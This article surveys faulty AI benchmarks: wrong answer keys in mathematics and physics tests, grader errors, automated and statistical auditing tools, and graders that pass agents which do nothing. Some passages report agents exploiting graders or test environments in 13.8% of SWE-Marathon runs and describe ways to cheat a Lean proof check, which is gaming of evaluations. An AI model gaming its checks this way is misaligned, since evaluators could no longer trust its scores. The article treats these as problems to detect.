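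Test makers have tried other ways around this conflict between fairness and realism. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, states nearly everything in advance. One task asks for a version of a software library that is at least 5,000 times faster, and specifies what the hidden tests will compare. This is fair but unrealistic, because few managers write such detailed instructions. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* criticises SWE-bench Pro for similarly detailed instructions, and counts about 39 code symbols in those for the Open Library item. Tasks in Senior SWE-Bench have short, informal instructions, and an AI agent writes new tests to suit each submitted solution. Solutions therefore don't have to use fixed function names, but the score depends on how well the agent writes tests.

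In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the AI system gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves identically. The system can experiment with the finished program to find out what is required, so the instructions don't have to list every detail. An AI agent wrote the tests here too. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks of the same type, with extra checks for duplicate tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat.

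Cheating remains a problem on longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long programming tasks, and leading agents solve fewer than 30% of them. Agents tried to exploit the grader or the test environment in 13.8% of runs, even though the benchmark's makers had reviewed both for loopholes.

Tasks built from private code are better protected against memorisation, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a top score of 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks from code that it licensed from companies. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one impossible task would reduce the highest possible score to 90%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. Ganhotra notes that the company disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it. The faults in the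 pylint and sympy items were found because anyone could compare the issue, the fix and the tests.

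## Wrong answer keys in expert-written mathematics and physics tests

In 2026, audits of leading mathematics and physics tests found errors in a large share of the problems. The faults in SWE-bench came from reusing software tests that programmers had written for one another, whereas these tests use new problems written by experts. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with the expert's. A mistake anywhere in the working can make the expert's answer wrong, and few people can check a problem that takes a specialist hours or days.

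### FrontierMath and the audit of its 350 problems

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test the limits of the best models. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, more than 60 mathematicians from over a dozen countries wrote the problems, and expert mathematicians vetted them. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

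The model can reason at length and run Python code. It must then submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Grading is therefore quick and needs no human judgement, but it is accurate only if the answer key is correct.

In January 2026 Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4, one with a defective grader and one with a mistake in its wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved both after Epoch AI fixed them. Two problems account for about four percentage points of the score on a set of 48 private problems. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, which differed from the one its author intended.

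A much larger review followed. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. After human review, the final count was higher, at 147 of 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that 123 problems were corrected and 5 removed in the lower tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. The second version, released on 12 June 2026, has 338 problems. Errors were about as common in the lower tiers (43%) as in Tier 4 (38%), so the extreme difficulty of the research-level problems can't fully explain them.

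Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model scored higher on the new version, while the rankings stayed similar. Northcutt et al. and Guo found a similar pattern with mislabelled images. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

These corrections also change how an older result should be read. In October 2025, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that they could solve less than 70%. The audit later found no error in 58% of the problems. These may not be the same problems the models solved, since a model's answer can match the key of a faulty problem. Still, some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models were probably faulty.

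### Can the corrections explain GPT-5.5's rise from 35% to 73%?

The reported Tier 4 score of GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, rose from 35% to 73% with the new version of the test. The model was the same, and counting the problems shows that the corrections can explain most of the rise but not quite all of it.

At least one of GPT-5.5's new passes must have come from a problem that Epoch AI left unchanged. The model's old score of 35% on 48 private problems means 17 passes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the new score of 73% means 30 passes on the 41 private ones. The changes would have helped GPT-5.5 most if it had failed all seven problems that were removed and all 12 that were corrected, and now passed all 12. Removing the seven would raise its score to 41%, and passing the 12 would bring it to 29 passes, or 71%, which is still one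 pass short.

A single pass could easily be luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, for a total of eight different problems.

However, the assumption of 12 passes out of 12 is generous. If GPT-5.5 passed the corrected problems at the same rate as the untouched ones (17 of 29, or 59%), it would pass about seven of the 12 and reach 24 passes in all. Six passes would then need another explanation, such as luck or different test settings. GPT-5.5 also reportedly helped find many of the errors, which may matter because a model whose answer leads reviewers to correct a key will usually pass the corrected problem.

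Another possible concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The GPT-5 Pro runs show no sign that this helped. Five of the eight problems the model solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, so it solved a larger share of those than of the problems OpenAI had.

### The re-grading of six physics benchmarks

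Physicists had reason to doubt the published scores, because many found the latest models strong in their own work, yet the models did poorly on leading physics tests. A team led from Yale University investigated this mismatch in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026). They examined six benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite final answer.

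Three of the six draw on existing exercises and exams: UGPhysics (undergraduate questions), PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems). Specialists wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, which deals with how large numbers of particles behave in materials. CritPt has 70 challenges from across current physics research.

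The team did not have enough experts to check everything. On HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks of existing exercises, it audited only the questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were 250 of these. Physics PhD students read the question, the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, and then gave one of three verdicts:

- Benchmark error: the question or its key is defective. Wrong keys, ambiguous wording, contradictory conditions and missing assumptions all count, provided that a reader could not work out the missing assumption.
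- Grader error: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- Model error: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

The reviewers found that only 12 of the 250 rejected answers (5%) were model errors. They attributed 143 rejections to the question or key and 95 to the grader. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question in the audited set, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired faulty ones where they could. The table gives the verdicts and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after correction. Each score is the average success rate over four attempts (mean@4), except the earlier CritPt score, which averages five.

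| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Many of the grader errors are very simple. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight *P* sit on a table with a rope around them, and a fourth rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was *P*/(3√6), and the key is √6*P*/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the grader compares the structure of the two formulas and scored the answer zero.

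A grader that rejects certain ways of writing a formula can also change the ranking of models, because it mostly hurts the models that write that way. A wrong key, by contrast, counts against every model that solves the problem. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last before the corrections, 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 behind Claude Fable 5. After the corrections it was first, and all three models were within three points of one another. So although the rankings on the two versions of FrontierMath were similar, correcting other tests may change their rankings.

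### A wrong key in Humanity's Last Exam

One HLE-Physics question concerns two observers who look at the same four stars while moving relative to each other. Motion changes the apparent directions of the stars. The first observer sees the same angle between every pair. The second sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. Writing *θ*ᵢⱼ for the angle that the second observer sees between stars *i* and *j*, the question asks for

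(1 − cos *θ*₁₄) / (1 − cos *θ*₃₄)

The question doesn't give star 4's position as seen by the second observer, but relativity makes it possible to solve the problem without it. For light from any two stars, the product of the two energies and 1 − cos of the angle between the rays is the same for both observers. If the second observer measures the energy of the light from each star *i* as *D*ᵢ times the first observer's value, then the second observer's 1 − cos for stars *i* and *j* must equal the first observer's divided by *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ. The first observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars, so the first observer's 1 − cos is a constant *c*, and the second observer's is *c*/(*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ).

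The ratio in the question is then *c*/(*D*₁*D*₄) divided by *c*/(*D*₃*D*₄), which is *D*₃/*D*₁. Star 4 has dropped out. The same step with star 2 in place of star 4 shows that *D*₃/*D*₁ also equals (1 − cos *θ*₁₂)/(1 − cos *θ*₂₃), and the question gives both of these angles. The answer is

(1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The key is −√2, which is impossible for any arrangement of stars because 1 − cos *θ* is never negative. According to the reviewer, the question's writer got the algebra right but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line.

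Other faulty questions have no single right answer. One CritPt challenge was to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet, but the question left out the formula for the energy. Physicists describe a particle's spin with either of two standard sets of quantities, one twice the size of the other. The energy depends on the product of two spins, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The corrected question includes the formula.

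In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. A 2026 project called HLE-Verified then systematically checked and revised the exam. Ansari and colleagues note that it reported substantially higher scores after expert correction. The Yale-led audit found faults in at least 43% of the text-only physics questions (86 of 202), about the same share as in FrontierMath.

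### How firm are the corrected scores?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit because the team removed 86 questions that the model had failed in the audit run. The model passed about 96 of 202 questions per attempt before the audit and about 91 of the remaining 116 afterwards. The corrected score therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to remove those questions.

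Of the 84 HLE-Physics questions that two people reviewed, 24 received different verdicts, and a third review settled each case. In 13 of these disagreements, one reviewer attributed the failure to the benchmark and the other to the model. If all 13 questions were restored and counted as failures, the score would be about 71%, still far above 47%. Nobody reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, and auditing only failures can bias a corrected score.

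CMT-Benchmark provides firmer evidence. Specialists examined all 50 of its questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the team used the same grader before and after. The model passed about 30 questions before the repairs and 43 after, on almost the same set. But only one specialist handled each question, and a repair that spells out an assumption may also make a question easier. The team says the repairs left the physics of each task as hard as before.

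Of the three specialist-written tests, CritPt has the largest gap between old and new scores, and the cause of its gap is the least certain. Its official answers are secret and its grading service reports only a total, so the reviewers had to solve the challenges themselves. They covered 56 of the 70, repaired 19 and dropped two. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 when graded against the reviewers' answers. The choice of challenges can't explain the gap. The official score of 32.3% amounts to about 23 passes out of 70, and if all 23 were among the 56, the official score on those would still be only about 40%. Either the official keys and grader reject many correct answers, or the reviewers' keys are wrong in the same places as the model's answers. The second possibility deserves some weight because the reviewers could use AI tools, although they had to verify the results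 independently.

A separate check by Anthropic makes the first explanation more likely. Its experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts on the corrected version. This is about the same as the score in the Yale-led study, which used a different model, different corrections and a different judge.

The re-grading also reports GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 on CritPt, which was 94.4%, meaning that the model solved 51 of the 54 remaining challenges at least once in four attempts. Its mean@4 was 87.5%. The gap is wider on HLE-Physics, where pass@4 was 91.4% and mean@4 was 78.7%. A physicist who asks the model once should expect the mean@4 rate, since benefiting from the pass@4 rate requires four attempts and the ability to recognise the right answer among them.

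The model also made real mistakes on the corrected tests. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at most once in four attempts. In one, it worked out three numbers correctly (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model treated the fragments' landing points as if the fragments had landed at the same moment. In these cases the model knew the relevant physics but lost track of what the question asked, or did not check that a result applied.

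### TheoPhysEval and the physicists' own mistakes

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) designed *TheoPhysEval* to avoid most of these problems. They collected 50 problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the published literature. Some contributors took results from their private notes, but more altered a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by moving it from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one.

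The team changed questions that asked for formulas to ask for numbers instead, to prevent the kind of grader error found in PHYBench. One contributor had asked for a general formula for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for quantities such as the particle's mass and speed, and graded the resulting number. They kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations. They ran each AI agent once with web search and once without.

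With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. These results are quite uncertain because they come from one run on only 50 problems. A 95% interval for Astra's success rate extends from about 89% to just under 100%.

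Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. When the organisers showed it the human solutions to the others and asked where it had gone wrong, its response attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The contributors then found and corrected subtle errors in their own work, and in every such case Astra's original answer was right. The corrections raised its score from just under 90% to 98%, which implies that four or five answer keys had been wrong, about a tenth of the test.

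Leading specialists wrote these keys, and many were adapting calculations they had already published. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the wrong answers. He told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his old papers a day and that it returns comments on nearly all of them. If published research contains this many mistakes, test questions that an expert writes and nobody else solves will contain them too.

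In the problem that Astra failed, the solver must find an equation that would produce a given curve. The author chose the equation first and drew the curve from it, and so had information that no solver could have. The intended solution also involves some play on the terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers do sometimes have to find the physics behind imprecise data.

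The 98% can't be compared with a measured expert baseline, because nobody gave the problems to a second group of physicists under the same conditions. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that an expert from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. One organiser, Suvrat Raju, took about a day to adapt a calculation from a paper he had co-written. The wrong keys suggest how a second group might have done, since the problem writers got about one in ten wrong even on problems they had chosen themselves.

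Contamination also works differently here than in SWE-bench. Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 without web search, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas in research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Knowing the literature is a legitimate part of a physicist's skill, and it would not alone supply the answers, which were unpublished as far as the team knew. However, the team can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

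### Why near-perfect calculation has not brought breakthroughs

Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics but have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. One might expect such breakthroughs if agents can do almost any calculation that a specialist can pose.

Their main explanation is that calculation comes late in research. A physicist first has to construct a theory, decide which questions about it are worth asking, and turn one into a calculation with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* begins after these steps, when a contributor has already found a well-posed problem and knows that existing techniques will solve it.

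They also describe two weaknesses they have noticed in current agents. When a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would. When asked to propose new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues stress that these are impressions from their own work, which they cannot quantify, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

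Ansari and colleagues add a small test of the same point. They applied the kind of agent software that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures to several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress on these and did not fully solve any. The team does not say how many problems it tried or how much computing it used, so the result is weak evidence about what agents could do with more effort. It does fit the explanation that the agents lack some ability other than calculation.

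In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the 98% score supports a claim about a criterion, success on well-posed research calculations. A claim about the ability to do physics research would need evidence about choosing problems and constructing theories, which a test with an answer key can hardly provide. Raju told Kagan-Kans that *TheoPhysEval* would not have a second version, because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could and, in Raju's view, open research questions are not suitable for an evaluation.

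### What machine-checked proofs settle

Epoch AI took the opposite view for mathematics and built a benchmark that consists entirely of open questions and needs no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

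An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A program called Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the statement in the benchmark, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and passes a second full check by Lean's core checker. This blocks obvious ways to cheat, such as changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Barring a bug in Lean or Comparator, an accepted proof is correct, so this procedure would have caught the error in the star problem.

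Other ways of grading open problems are less reliable or more laborious. Answers to an earlier Epoch AI benchmark are objects that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI removed two of the benchmark's problems in July 2026 because the test programs might have missed correct solutions. A project called First Proof uses human referees, who can reward clear or original arguments. But judging 39 submissions took 30 referees, and the work must be repeated for each new AI system.

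Lean does not guarantee that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Google DeepMind's open-source library supplied 50 of the 68 statements, and an AI system translated the other 18 into Lean. Bloom reviewed the translations. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts, that errors may remain, and that Epoch AI was seeking further expert review. A wrong formal statement would have much the same effect as a wrong answer key, because a model could pass by proving something other than what Erdős asked.

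Even a faithful translator may have to choose between meanings. In an earlier project by another team, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem involving "density", a word mathematicians define in several ways. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while it remained open under a third. The mathematics was correct, but people still had to decide whether the problem was solved.

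Machine checking also requires an AI system to write its argument in Lean, and it may fail to do so even when the argument is valid, particularly if the proof relies on known theorems missing from Lean's library. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A failure on *FrontierMath Erdős* can therefore mean either that the model didn't find a solution or that it reached its spending limit while writing one in Lean.

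Some of the 68 problems may have no solution, because a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Nobody knows how many problems are like this, if any, so the highest achievable score is also unknown. With FrontierMath, by contrast, experts could in principle settle whether each problem was sound, given enough work.

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, a score of 3%, and the other four models resolved none. A test on which nearly every model scores zero distinguishes between models as poorly as a saturated one, so these results don't help decide whether Claude Fable 5.1 is better at mathematics than GPT-5.5.

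The budget also affected the score. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, the oldest on the list, which Erdős first considered in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. However, Epoch AI had underestimated Astra's prices, and the solution turned out to have cost $405, so it did not count. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra brought its total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

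Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, two months after the benchmark's release. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A score of 3% accurately recorded what one attempt at $300 achieved, but it was a poor guide to how many of the problems AI could solve that autumn. The published solutions will also end up in training data. Epoch AI says it can handle this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends, which will shrink the benchmark with each new generation of models.

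## How faulty items are found: audits by people, statistics and AI agents

Experts who audit a benchmark by hand have to rework its items one at a time, as OpenAI's engineers and the Yale-led physics team did. Few benchmarks get this much attention. AI agents can now give every item a first reading for less than a dollar, and a statistical method can pick out suspicious items before anyone reads them.

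### An AI auditor for 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. The team ran it on 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks. AI companies cite some of these benchmarks when they release leading models, and the rest come from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The team audited only a sample of each big benchmark, usually 100 to 500 items.

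The tool consists of two AI agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.7, and works in four steps:

1. The first agent downloads the benchmark's code and data and works out what counts as one item. It then writes a program that lists each item's instructions, reference answer, tests and other files.
2. The second agent starts afresh on each item and opens these files. In static mode it sees only the item. In trajectory mode it also reads records of AI systems attempting the item.
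3. It compares the instructions with the tests and considers a fixed question: if five competent developers saw only the instructions, would most of them produce a solution that the tests accept?
4. It reports any fault in the instructions, the software environment or the grading, along with the files that prove it, a severity rating and a suggested repair.

A fault is major if no amount of expertise could overcome it, for instance when the tests check something other than what the instructions ask for. It is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with effort. Difficulty alone doesn't count as a fault.

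One faulty item is a command-line task from Terminal-Bench 2. The AI system must run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The test checks for the keyboard connection at one exact file path, which the instructions don't give. The auditing agent rated this a major fault, and a human reviewer agreed.

In static mode, the agent found major faults in 25.7% of the items and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in AI safety. In one safety benchmark, the agent reported major faults in 115 of the 116 items, which suggests either that those items share a flaw or that the agent misinterpreted the benchmark.

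On SWE-bench Verified, the static audit found major faults in 21 of the 500 items and minor ones in 36, whereas OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty items among the 138 they examined. On SWE-bench Pro, the static audit found major faults in 12% of the public items and minor ones in 19%. Together these match OpenAI's estimate that about 30% were broken, but the major faults alone fall far short of it. An auditor's estimate therefore depends heavily on how serious a fault must be for an item to count as broken rather than awkward.

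### The rise in scores after filtering

Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged items raises average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. A chart in their appendix shows that these are percentage points and that the team removed items with minor faults as well as major ones. The best system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. When only items with major faults were removed, it rose to 84.1%, and the average gain was about five points.

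The smaller gain is more meaningful, because a competent developer can solve an item with a minor fault, and removing such items may simply make the test easier. A higher score is also not evidence that the removed items were faulty, since removing any group of items that models fail unusually often will raise the average. Judging from the recalculated scores, the wider filter removed roughly 100 of the 500 items, and the best system had passed about a third of those, compared with 91% of the rest. The same gap would appear if the removed items were sound but hard.

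The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places. Lower in the ranking, the wider filter moved one system up eight places and another down eight, although their original scores were only two points apart.

### Checking the auditor

The best evidence that the flags are accurate comes from fixes that other people proposed independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes for 21 faults that could mislead an AI system. In trajectory mode, the auditor found 14 of these faults and came close on another three. It also flagged 11 tasks for which the maintainers had proposed no fixes. Reviewers checked 11 findings on seven of these tasks and fully confirmed eight of the findings. The auditor also independently rated the pylint and sympy items from OpenAI's audit as having major faults.

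Reviewers also checked 56 major findings from the static audit and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could read records of attempts, 92% of 25 findings were fully correct. If 73% of major findings were correct across all benchmarks, the share of items with major faults would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of which covered medicine or safety, the fields with the most flags. The reviewers also checked only flagged items, so the true share could be higher than 25.7% if the auditor missed enough faults.

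The audit cost about $0.60 per item, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 items. At that price a benchmark's makers could afford to run it before release, and they would lose only the time spent dismissing any false alarms.

### BenchGuard and contradictions between files

A cheaper tool, BenchGuard, sends a model one request per task, containing the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the software environment. The model looks for contradictions among them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, explain that experts overlook such contradictions because the choices they made while solving a problem seem obvious to them afterwards, and they forget to state them.

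The team first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had already helped validate. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions name a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters, but the grading script searches the list for the name "Foscarnet", so a solver who follows the instructions fails.

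The audit itself found these 12 defects, so they don't show how many it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a better estimate because experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate faults. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model found 13 (54.2%). Running all five on the 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38. Four of the study's six authors work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, but the experts made their revisions independently of BenchGuard.

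Pooling five models also produces many more reports to read. The five made 383, of which 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Sorting these took under an hour. Most were quibbles or defensible scientific choices, but 24, concerning five tasks, pointed to probable faults that the experts had missed. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, and all five models reported this.

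### Item response theory

Designers of school and university exams have a way to find bad questions from the results alone. Item response theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker and the question as follows:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the ability of the person or model and *d* is the difficulty of the item, both on the same scale. When *θ* and *d* are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Researchers record which models passed which items, and a program finds the values of *θ*, *d* and *a* that make those results most probable.

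The table shows the chance of success on three invented items:

| Model's ability | Average item (*a* = 1.5, *d* = 0) | Hard item (*a* = 1.5, *d* = 2) | Suspect item (*a* = −1.5, *d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*θ* = −2) | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Middling (*θ* = 0) | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Strong (*θ* = 2) | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Most models fail the hard item, but the strong ones still do best on it. On the suspect item, stronger models succeed less often, which the formula can fit only if *a* is negative. The usual explanation is a wrong answer key. Strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weaker ones match the key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

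Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks with fixed answer options. They added a lower limit to the curve to allow for guessing, and an upper limit for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once with an upper limit of 100% and once with 0%, and flagged the 874 items for which the second curve matched the results better.

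Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (having no single best answer), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out the subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. One flagged item has two replies about business etiquette in Japan, and the one marked as better in the answer key claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. However, 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items is over 500, so the method found only a little more than half of the mislabelled or subjective items.

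The precision figures also depend on an AI system. Land and Bikel had about 20,000 items to label, so they used GPT-5.4 to assess the arguments of several strong models and decide which answer keys were wrong. If strong models make the same mistake about an item, both the flag and the check on it will be wrong.

Much of the method's success comes from counting how many of the best models disagree with the answer key. Ranking items by that count alone, using the ten best models, gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 95% for the full method. The method needs many models. With only seven, its precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%. It also can't assess an item on which every model gives the same answer, so it would miss the impossible coding items that all models fail.

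A sound item can also look suspect if weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as candidates for human review. The flags can also be used to check for contamination. One model, built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the keys in training.

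### A sound item and a wrong judge

A correct answer can be marked wrong even when the question and its answer key are both sound, as happened with PHYBench's comparison of formulas. AI judges make this mistake too. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that an automatic judge can't mark against a single answer, such as those that ask for a proof. They published the result as Omni-MATH-2.

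On the remaining 4,181 problems, they graded five models with two AI judges: Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and GPT-5 mini. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the problems or answer keys. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it failed to recognise equal expressions.

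The 96.4% applies only to disagreements, which made up about 8% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same under both judges, so Omni-Judge's errors for and against it must have roughly cancelled out. The errors did not cancel out for other models. Switching the judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place and raised one model's score on the hardest problems by 12 points. An audit that checks only questions and answer keys would miss these judging errors.

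Both judges failed on some of the problems the team had set aside. One problem was to find the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and a judge marked the reply wrong.

### An agent that passes by doing nothing

Most of the faults described so far lower scores, but others raise them, and these are easier to overlook because nobody complains when a system passes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers both kinds of fault. It requires that an item be solvable only by a system with the intended capability, and that the grader pass only real solutions. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

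Their clearest example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in an airline's or a shop's database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the correct version. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

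An agent that does nothing passes any task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. Such tasks make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set, so a program that returns empty replies scores 38% on the airline set, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. In the formula for faulty items, the empty program has *p* = 0 and *g* = 1, so its whole score comes from *b* = 0.38. Testing a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem before release.

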